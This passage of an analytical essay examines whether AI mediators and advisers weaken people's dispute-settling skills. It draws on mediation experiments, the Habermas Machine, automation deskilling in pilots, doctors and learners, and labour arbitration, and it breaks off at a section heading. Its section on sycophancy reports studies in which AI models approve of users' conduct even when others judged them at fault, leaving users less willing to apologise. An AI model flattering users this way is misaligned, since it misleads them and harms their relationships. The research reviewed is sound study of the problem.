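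The AI and human mediators differed much more clearly in how they behaved. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. In one message it proposed two complete packages, the first combining a short apology from the buyer with a 20% store credit and a change to the seller's review. One human mediator simply told the pair that they would both have to compromise. Hale and Gratch say that language models may naturally be evaluative mediators, meaning that they propose solutions.

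This matters for learning because finding a trade takes several skills. Ruth has to discover what Daniel cares about, decide what she could give up and make him an offer. She still has to do all of that if a mediator draws terms out of the parties, perhaps by asking what she would give in return for quiet nights. If the mediator proposes the terms, she only has to accept or reject them. The mediators in the experiment could also see how each side had divided its points, so the AI could find a trade without anyone explaining what they wanted. A real mediator would have to ask, and disputants would get some practice from answering.

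The AI also asked more questions about the parties' positions and did more active listening than the novices, whose messages mostly served one purpose each. It did more of nearly everything than these untrained strangers, including what a facilitative mediator does. Hale and Gratch did not test trained mediators or a version of the AI instructed to ask questions and never suggest terms. Comparing the AI with that version would reveal more about skills than comparing it with people.

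People might also learn to mediate by copying the AI. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (March 2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues had 98 novices mediate the jersey dispute between two human players, then compared what each novice did with what GPT-4o would have done. The more a novice behaved like the model, the better the parties did and the better they felt about it. This is only a correlation, and a manageable dispute may lead people and models to react in similar ways. In a separate test, 71 of 106 people preferred a message from the older GPT-4 to one from a novice, without knowing which was which.

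A trainee mediator could learn from studying an AI mediator's messages. The parties to a dispute may learn less, because they are focused on the outcome, such as getting a refund.

### When to step in

A mediator who waits gives the parties a chance to settle the dispute themselves, so timing affects how much practice they get. The evidence on this point conflicts.

Hale and colleagues had GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded, unmediated jersey disputes and rate after each exchange how much the parties needed a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that the parties settled. They were also higher when the parties had reported more frustration. The model could apparently distinguish disputes that were going badly from those the parties could manage alone.

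Models did far worse in a test of disputes between people from different cultures. In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models ten-turn conversations and asked them to pick the one turn when a mediator should speak. In one example, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbour. The correct turn was always from the third to the eighth, so a random guess within that range would be right about 16.7% of the time.

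| Model | Chose the correct turn | Chose too early a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 12.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 11.3% | 79.9% |

Most of the models picked an early turn more or less regardless of what the speakers had said. Telling them to reason step by step made five of the six less accurate.

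A real mediator that behaved like this would interrupt Ruth and Daniel before they had properly begun to disagree. But the result is probably weak evidence about current systems, because all six models are old, several are very small, and far stronger ones now exist. The problem also seems easy to correct. After Lee and colleagues trained three of the smaller models on about 1,500 of the conversations, each found the right turn more than 91% of the time.

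GPT-4o-mini wrote the test conversations, and the "correct" turn for stepping in is the one at which the researchers had told GPT-4o-mini to start the conflict. A good human mediator might let Ryan and Mia argue for a few turns first. A model that always spoke up at the first sign of conflict would score perfectly on this test, but it might be a poor mediator for people who need practice settling their own disputes.

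Other tests of AI mediators involve no real disputants either. In *SoCRATES* (2026), AI agents act out the conflicts. For *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025), Li, Alnaibari and colleagues collected 737 heated threads from the discussion site Reddit and had twelve models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, write messages to calm them. AI judges gave each model an average score between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10. When another model simulated users' replies to some of these messages, the language became less toxic, but the simulated users were almost as argumentative as before. Such tests are an inexpensive way to compare mediators, but they can't show whether people who use one become less able to settle disputes themselves.

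### The Habermas Machine

In the jersey experiment, people at least had to answer an opponent. The Habermas Machine, the Google DeepMind system that Audrey Tang likened to sending robots to the gym, removes even that. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it for political questions and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. Suppose that five residents of Ruth's street used it to agree on a rule about dogs at night:

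1. Each resident spends five minutes privately writing a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts a number of candidate statements on behalf of the group.
3. A second model predicts, from each resident's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system runs an election with the predicted rankings and shows the residents the statements that do best. They rank these themselves, which produces a winner.
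5. Each resident privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, the residents rank those, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election favours compromises. Suppose the candidates are a ban on dogs outdoors at night, a rule that they come in at eleven, and no rule at all. The second model predicts that two of the five residents would rank them in that order, two would rank them in the reverse order, and one would put the eleven o'clock rule first. Although that rule is the first choice of only one resident, it beats each of the other options by three votes to two. It therefore wins under the Schulze method, a way of counting ranked votes that elects any candidate that beats each of the others head to head.

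To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups in which one member acted as mediator and wrote statements for the rest. The mediators were trained for the task and could earn a generous bonus, but they were not professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time, so the critiques seem to have helped.

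People's opinions also moved closer together. A group's agreement score is the percentage of its members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group that splits four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's written opinions with no mediator, and their scores did not change. These people were strangers and did not talk to each other either, so the experiment does not show that AI mediation brings people closer together than a conversation would. Opinions also converged in a similar way on the questions where the human mediator's statement won, which Tessler and colleagues take as a sign that the procedure may matter more than the AI.

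*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the method's developers, accepts that participants never deal with each other directly. It describes the method as an extreme version of the "caucus", in which a mediator meets each party alone. People may say what they really think when nobody else is watching. But the paper concedes that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent, and that these may matter more for resolving a conflict than agreeing on the text of a document. An agreement could also fail later if the people who have to carry it out do not trust each other.

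Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, had made a similar objection in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*. He compares the participants to people shut in separate pods, and argues that the most valuable democratic work happens when people deal with the friction between them. He also points out, correctly, that the 2024 experiments did not measure whether people came to respect or trust each other more. Participants did, however, often report that they had learned about other points of view.

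People who use the machine still practise some dispute skills. Ruth would state her view and say what is wrong with a draft, but she would not have to listen to Daniel, persuade him, or find out how he reacts when she gives way. A street that settled everything like this might end up with sensible rules about dogs and residents who had hardly spoken to each other. Tessler and colleagues suggest neighbourhood associations and school boards as some of the most practical places to use such a system. People now get practice at disagreeing in person in these places.

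Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of group discussions in which either AI or humans did tasks such as summarising and moderating. People were less willing to join when AI did these tasks, and expected the discussion to be worse. In a small community, that reluctance could keep older ways of settling disputes in use. It could also leave the neighbours who most dislike the technology out of AI-mediated agreements.

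### Advice that takes one side

Before Ruth talks to Daniel, she may ask a chatbot whether she is in the right. If it flatters her, she may never offer him a compromise or even talk to him.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often AI models approve of people's actions. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, thousands of descriptions of personal situations. On ordinary requests for advice, human respondents approved of what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' average approval rate was 48 percentage points higher. The paper's widely quoted summary, that AI affirms users "49% more often" than humans do, also seems to refer to percentage points.

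A harder test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided in every case that they had, but the models still approved of their behaviour 51% of the time on average. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports rates for individual models from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, so sycophancy on this scale is avoidable.

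Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with a total of 2,405 participants, to test how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. All participants then rated how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, take the first step or change their behaviour.

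| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who had the approving AI with those who had the disapproving one. The most realistic experiment produced the smallest effects. A 10% drop in willingness to repair is about half a point on a seven-point scale.

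The AI's replies also affected what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those with the disapproving AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the approving one. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference. Neither a colder tone nor a label saying the reply came from AI reduced the effect.

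People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% better, trusted the model that gave them more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some called it objective. A habit could form because the adviser that makes Ruth least likely to talk to Daniel is also the one she is most likely to consult next time. If Daniel has an adviser like that as well, both of them will be surer that the other is to blame when they meet. Cheng and colleagues did not bring the two sides of a conflict together, so they could not observe what happens in such a meeting.

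In the imagined dilemmas, outsiders had already decided that the person was at fault. Nobody had made that judgement in the live chats, so some of the participants who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

### How well the finding holds up

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral comparison. One AI told people they were right and the other told them they were wrong. Some of the gap could therefore have arisen because criticism made people more willing to apologise, not because flattery made them less willing. Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

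A second team, which included two of the same researchers, did use a neutral AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral model. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic model did not blame the other person in the conflict more, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

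This counts against the simplest reading of the *Science* paper, in which flattery turns people against each other, but does not refute the paper, because blame and perspective-taking are different from willingness to apologise. If people hear neutral replies as mild approval, both groups may also have felt encouraged, which would hide an effect. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent check. An experiment with all three kinds of AI, a group with no AI and the original questions about repair would help to settle the matter. Cheng and colleagues also treated approval as either present or absent, whereas *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) proposes a five-level scale, which would let researchers test how much approval is too much.

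The published response has mostly been about how flattery affects relationships over time. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the psychologist Anat Perry's commentary in *Science*, "In defense of social friction", for the idea that constant affirmation from AI may change what people expect from each other.

In a three-week experiment, 1,364 Americans were assigned either to have 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to have no AI to talk to. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and were no less humble about their own opinions.

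These effects are small and self-reported. A shorter experiment by the same team bears more directly on the question of practice. In it, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an AI, then said what they expected from a conversation about it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic model expected to need more effort to make themselves understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough. People who feel that way about a quarrel are less likely to take it to a friend who might disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that fewer or shallower conversations could affect social skills such as perspective-taking, but they did not measure whether people had fewer conversations.

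Offering people a better adviser may not help much. When 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best rather than that its advice was the most useful.

### The missing second session

All of these experiments ended before a loss of skill could appear. Hale and Gratch recorded one dispute per seller. The Habermas Machine's longest trial ran for three weekly sessions and used the machine every time. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do about a conflict but did not check whether they did it. The three-week trial measured attitudes and satisfaction but included no dispute for participants to settle.

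Studies that come closer to measuring skill often rely on self-reports. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students spent eight to ten minutes with an AI or a human mediator to prepare for a staged quarrel with a roommate over chores, guests and quiet hours. Before and after the session, they rated how confident they felt and how ready they were to understand the other person. Such ratings can rise without any change in ability. After a pleasant conversation with a patient listener, a student may feel ready for a roommate who is much harder to talk to.

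The obvious next step is to test people again without the AI, as researchers have done with other kinds of automation. Hale and Gratch's sellers could return a month later for a new dispute with no mediator, and researchers could compare those who had used the AI with those who had argued alone. The study would need nearly 400 people in each group, about seven times as many as Hale and Gratch had, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in impasses from 50% to 60%. Participants would also have to settle many disputes with the AI's help over several months first, because a single 20-minute session is too short to weaken their ability to argue.

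## Studies of what people can do when automation is taken away

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how computer control changes the work of industrial plant operators. Designers regard operators as unreliable, so they automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. Operators spend most shifts watching and take over only when something goes wrong.

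An operator's job demands the most skill when the automation fails and he has to take over, but by then he has had little recent practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and then corrects too far. Bainbridge argued that years of watching an automated plant can turn an experienced operator back into a novice. He then can't tell whether the fault or his own corrections are making the plant swing. Ruth could have the same trouble after ten years of AI mediation. If Daniel slams the door on her, she may not know whether he is touchy about the dog or she put the matter badly.

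Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. People gain this sort of knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens, so a classroom course is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge described never-skilling decades before AI could write a sentence. She reported a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants were former manual operators, who were relying on skills that their successors would never have.

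She recommended letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, training them on simulators. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to cover general strategies as well as particular emergencies. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice, so the most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training. By the same reasoning, an AI mediator that broke down every week would weaken its users' skills less than one that broke down every ten years.

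Bainbridge supported her argument with a few studies of process control, but she did not test how much skill operators lost. Some people also keep up a skill without being told to because they like using it. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to stay through the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

### Checking a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge thought an operator whose only job is to watch has a nearly impossible task, because even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge those decisions.

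*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviewed the experiments on complacency. It concluded that people become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Parasuraman had shown the pattern in the 1990s with volunteers who worked through a simplified flight simulation while an automated system watched the gauges. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They monitored the gauges well when that was their only task.

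Ruth is therefore most likely to miss the words "on weekdays" in her settlement if the app has always been right before and she is cooking dinner while she reads. She would probably catch the mistake if she sat down and read the terms for five minutes. A warning to be careful might not get her to do that.

Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for each small change until the problem is too big to correct. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI mediator that smoothed over every row between Ruth and Daniel might similarly hide that they had come to loathe each other. When the service stopped, they would have a worse quarrel to settle than the one they started with.

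### Pilots with the automation switched off

The best evidence on which skills people keep comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. All had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two practised at least sometimes with all the aids off. None still practised navigating by radio beacon, the older method.

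The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact. While approaching the airport area with the aids off, they left their assigned course on one of 48 occasions. They missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots on seven of 48 occasions, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not significant. They sometimes did worse with some of the aids on than with none. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions with some of the aids on, but on only two of 32 with the aids off.

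The pilots had much more difficulty thinking ahead and keeping track of their position. All but one could still tune in a radio beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they had not forgotten the procedure. But four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must either land or abandon the approach, three went below the minimum permitted height, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without any such error.

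Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the altimeter, yet five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed the faulty one to the wrong altitude. Pilots who said they practised such failures in their regular training did no better. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which does not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

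About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. During the navigation exercises, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight computer on, and 5% with it off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the variation between pilots). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they don't. That may be right, but the absent-minded pilots may always have been poor navigators, and a single test of 16 people cannot separate the two explanations.

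The study also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation. The claim that their skills had faded therefore depends on assuming that they could once do what their licences required. An older experiment makes the claim more believable. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand control had lasted well, but their mental skills, including memory for procedures, had deteriorated significantly.

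Skill at flying by hand does not last for ever, though. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots each flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. This does not contradict the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, which counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. The later test measured small deviations, so it could detect a decline in skill that still left pilots flying well enough.

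### What aviation regulators did

Regulators have long had rules for pilots who stop flying. In the United States, a pilot may no longer fly on instruments after six months of inactivity, while the limit for flying by sight without passengers is almost two years. Casner and colleagues attribute this difference to the early research on forgetting. The rules do little about pilots who fly every week while a computer does the work.

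Regulators have mostly responded to that problem with advice. In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. The European regulator, EASA (2013), asked for a balance between using automation and keeping up manual skills, and said its recommendations were not mandatory. According to a revised EASA bulletin, some airlines required full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height.

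The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) goes further, advising airlines to identify suitable moments for manual flying on ordinary flights and holding every pilot responsible for being fully able to fly by hand. It is only guidance. In a separate safety alert, the FAA advised airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, without scientific evidence for the number. After decades of research on a well-defined skill, regulators still had no general figure for how much practice is enough, so any such figure for settling disputes between neighbours would be a guess.

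### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known field study of AI and deskilling comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. They compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI before it became routine with those they did without it afterwards. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

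If the doctors had really become worse at finding adenomas, they would be missing them in six more patients out of every hundred, which would be a serious loss. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* sets out several objections from critics. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do much of the searching. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same class of AI did not improve detection at all, so it would be odd for doctors to have come to depend on it.

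The difference between the patients is the most serious objection, because the study had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI. The secondary outcomes are a weaker objection, because advanced growths are rarer and a real decline in finding them would be harder to detect. People can also rely on a tool that does not work. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to a machine searching with them. If so, their habits had changed, but they could still have done the job. The study is a reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but it does not establish that these doctors lost a skill.

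The evidence on older tools is mixed. Chwalisz and colleagues used the calculator as their example of a tool that competes with a skill, yet *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators got better at arithmetic and problem-solving, probably because their teachers kept teaching mathematics. The evidence on satellite navigation looks worse. Habitual users had poorer spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, although people with a bad sense of direction may use it more.

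### Fractions, reading and logic puzzles

Randomised experiments avoid that difficulty, because chance decides who gets the AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three of them for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In one, 168 people in the United States answered practice reading questions for a college entrance test. After a short pretest, about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the next five questions. Everyone then answered three more questions without AI. People who had used the AI solved 76% of these, compared with 89% for the control group, and skipped more of them.

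The other two experiments used fraction problems. The AI already had the solution to each one, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
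| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first fractions experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that check by copying its answers, so more people who were weak at math stayed in the AI group. The researchers fixed this in the next experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping problems was no longer significant.

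These results are not deskilling in the usual sense, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. One explanation is that the control group had just worked through a dozen problems, while many in the AI group had missed that practice. Another is that people who get instant answers become less willing to struggle. The skipping partly supports this second explanation, but even if people would have solved all the extra questions they skipped, skipping would account for only about half the gap in each experiment. Liu and colleagues also paid people the same whether they were right or wrong, so people lost no money by giving up. They did not test anyone again the next day, so the effect may have worn off by then.

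In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to solve logic puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask an AI to reveal an object's position, then alone again. In the final round, those who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. This headline comparison does not come from the study's random assignment, because participants chose whether to ask. Those who found the puzzles hard, or cared less about them, may have asked more often and would have scored lower anyway.

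Wu and colleagues randomly assigned whether people could get AI help and how many points they lost for using it. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points. All three groups got faster between the first round and the last. People with no AI gained 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with the 0.18-point deduction gained 1.66, and those with the 0.1-point deduction gained 1.32. The evidence for a difference between the no-AI and 0.1-point groups was weak (p < .10 on a one-sided test, a lower bar than usual), though the order of the three groups is what a sceptic of AI would predict. In the final round the three groups were equally accurate, so at worst the people who had had AI help at 0.1 points had learned more slowly. They took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those with no AI.

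Another randomised experiment found no clear harm from access to AI by itself. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people in the United Kingdom practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test alone. People who had practised with an ordinary version of an AI assistant scored 62% and those who had practised without AI scored 65%, but the difference was not significant.

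Maier and colleagues think their assistant did less harm because it explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when someone explicitly asked for it. Fewer than 40% of the people with the ordinary version ever asked, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. Maier and colleagues' participants also knew beforehand that they would take the test alone, which gave them a reason to learn.

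But the two results may not conflict. The comparison between ordinary AI and no AI included only 283 people, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 11 percentage points worse with AI to five points better. That range includes the six-point loss that Liu and colleagues found. Both studies are consistent with a small average harm, or with a harm that falls mostly on people who ask for answers.

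### Forms of help that avoided the loss

How people used the AI seems to matter more than whether they used it. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. The groups had scored about equally on the pretest, but participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

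The results for the logic puzzles were similar. Wu and colleagues calculated how much of the 20 minutes each person spent thinking before asking for help. People who spent more time working alone improved more, while the number of requests made no difference after adjusting for initial ability. The researchers estimated that each extra minute of independent work went with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final round. This too is only a correlation, and the estimate is imprecise.

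Bastani and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence because they assigned the form of help at random. They gave some high-school students one of two versions of GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Students with the unrestricted version did better during practice but 17% worse than the control group on a later exam without AI. The other version, which gave hints but withheld full solutions, largely removed this loss.

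Maier and colleagues left the answers available and tried to change how people used the assistant instead. After each problem, some participants read a short note on how they had just used it, what that meant for their practice and what to look out for next. The notes roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer. They also raised the odds of solving a test problem alone by about 50%, though this estimate is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from a 2% fall to a 133% rise). The notes seem to have worked by breaking a habit. After asking for one full answer, people without the notes asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people who had them.

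Other participants earned fewer points the more help they asked for. They used the assistant less but did no better on the test, perhaps because the penalty discouraged all use, not just copying. So rationing an AI mediator might not be enough to protect its users' skills.

In a quarrel, the software could give the equivalent of a hint by asking Ruth what she thinks Daniel wants before it suggests any terms. It could give the equivalent of the notes by telling her afterwards that it had written most of her messages and thought of the trade. The AI in the jersey experiment instead proposed trade-offs itself. None of these designs made people better than those who had practised without AI. Participants who received the notes but no points penalty scored 67%, against 65% for the group that never had an assistant.

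### From cockpits to quarrels

Nobody in these studies was in a dispute. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, lists a decline in social interaction skills as a possible effect of deskilling but gives no data on it. The studies' results apply to Ruth and Daniel only to the extent that settling a quarrel is like flying a plane or adding fractions.

Ruth is less likely than a pilot to lose her skill, because she has many more chances to practise it. A pilot can practise landing a 747 only in a 747 or a simulator, but Ruth also deals with conflict with her sister, her manager and strangers on the train. Most of this practice continues if the app mediates only between neighbours, but much of it stops if she also asks a chatbot how to handle her sister and her manager. The range of conflicts that people take to AI may therefore matter more than how often they use it for any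 one kind.

Pilots' ability to control a plane by hand seems to have lasted because they had once practised it until it was automatic. Most adults have been listening, apologising and reading faces since childhood, so these basic social skills may last for the same reason. This would protect Ruth but not her grandson. Casner and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for future pilots if airlines cut back on basic training, and a boy who has taken every quarrel to a chatbot since he was twelve is in a similar position.

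Other parts of settling a dispute look more like the skills that gave the pilots trouble. Ruth has to keep track of what Daniel cares about, plan her next offer and notice when the conversation is going wrong. If the comparison holds, people who have relied on AI mediation for years would still be civil but find fewer good trades. This is a guess, but researchers could test it with the point scores described earlier.

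Settling a dispute is also more unpleasant than doing fractions, and it is very easy to avoid. Ruth can buy earplugs instead of knocking on the door of a man who may shout at her. The extra skipping in Liu and colleagues' experiments may therefore be the finding most relevant to disputes. If Ruth avoids the conversation, she never discovers that it would have gone better than she feared, and the next one seems no easier. She has a stronger reason to persist than people who earned the same whether or not they tried, since she wants to sleep. Even so, a community may be more likely to lose the willingness to have difficult conversations than the ability, and flattering advice from a chatbot could weaken that willingness further.

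Feedback is much slower in disputes than in flying or arithmetic. A pilot who drifts off altitude can see it on the altimeter within seconds, and people practising fractions saw the right answer after each mistake. Ruth may not find out for months that Daniel resents their agreement. A decline in her skill would therefore be hard for anyone to notice, including her. Relearning would also take longer, because she would learn little from each new quarrel.

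How a quarrel ends also depends on the other person. Suppose each neighbour has a 50% chance of being good at handling conflict, and AI reduces that to 40%. If one skilled person is enough to calm a row, the chance of having at least one falls from 75% to 64%. If both have to be skilled, perhaps because finding a trade requires each of them to explain what they want and to listen, the chance falls from 25% to 16%, a much larger proportional drop. A patient neighbour can make up for some of the other's lost skill, but when a task needs two competent people, individual test scores would understate the effect of that loss.

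Most quarrels between neighbours can wait, which gives people time to prepare that operators don't have in an emergency. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant, but a sudden emergency doesn't allow that. Ruth can sleep on the matter or talk to a friend before she goes next door. The same loss of skill would therefore do less harm to her than to a pilot, unless the row was about to turn violent.

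Airlines struggle to keep up skills that pilots rarely use, even though they have instructors, simulators and a regulator, which neighbours do not. Bainbridge advised spending the most on training where the automation is most reliable, but a town whose AI mediator almost never failed would find that expense very hard to justify.

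## Evidence from human arbitrators, mediators and outside enforcers

Unlike pilots and pupils, unions and employers have an opponent. In some places, the same unions and employers have bargained with each other for decades with a third party available to step in, so their records are a good place to check whether outside help weakens people's ability to settle. In 1963 Willard Wirtz, then the US Secretary of Labor, warned that bargainers would come to use arbitration as an "easy and habit forming release" from hard bargaining. Labour researchers call this the narcotic effect.

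They distinguish it from a "chilling effect", which requires no habit. Suppose a union asks for a 10% raise, the city offers 2%, and both expect an arbitrator to split the difference at 6%. If the city raises its offer to 4%, the expected award rises to 7%, so the city has a reason to keep its offer low. Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, ran laboratory negotiations with and without an arbitrator. About 10% failed without one, and about a third failed when an arbitrator could choose any award. Ruth might likewise offer Daniel nothing if she expects the app to propose the midpoint. She would not be using her negotiating skills, though she would still have them.

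### Police and firefighters in New York

New York State has one of the longest records. Its Taylor Law of 1967 let public employees bargain collectively but banned them from striking. When a city and its police or firefighters reached an impasse, they could get a mediator and then a fact-finder, who recommended terms that neither side had to accept. In 1974 the legislature gave police and firefighters binding arbitration, in which a panel of one member from each side and a neutral chair set the terms of the contract.

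In *Dependence on Impasse Procedures* (1978), Thomas Kochan and Jean Baderschneider studied bargaining histories from 1968 onwards. The share of union-employer pairs reaching impasse rose with every round of contract talks, from 41% in the first to 47%, 59%, 61% and 65%. The five largest cities in the sample reached impasse 90% of the time, and Buffalo did every time. However, 15% of police unions and 8% of firefighters' unions never did. Most of these rounds came before binding awards were introduced in 1974, so such awards cannot explain most of the rise. In those earlier rounds, outside neutrals could only persuade, which makes the rise more relevant to AI mediation.

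When arbitration was introduced, the probability of an impasse rose by another 16%. But the probability that a mediator would then bring the two sides to agreement also rose, by 13% to 18%.

These figures alone do not show that anyone had formed a habit. Prices were rising fast in the 1970s and many cities were short of money, which would have made contracts harder to agree on under any legal procedure.

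### Dependence or bad blood

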